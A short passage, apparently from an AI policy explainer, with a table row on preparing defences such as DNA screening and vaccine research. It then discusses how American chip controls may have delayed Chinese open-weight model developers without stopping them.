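| Prepare for the spread | DNA screening, software fixes, vaccine research | Too little time, or no good defence |

A measure can fail at one objective and succeed at another. American chip controls, for example, have not prevented Chinese companies from building leading open-weight models, but they may have delayed those companies and limited how many customers they can serve. A delay helps more if defenders use it to prepare.
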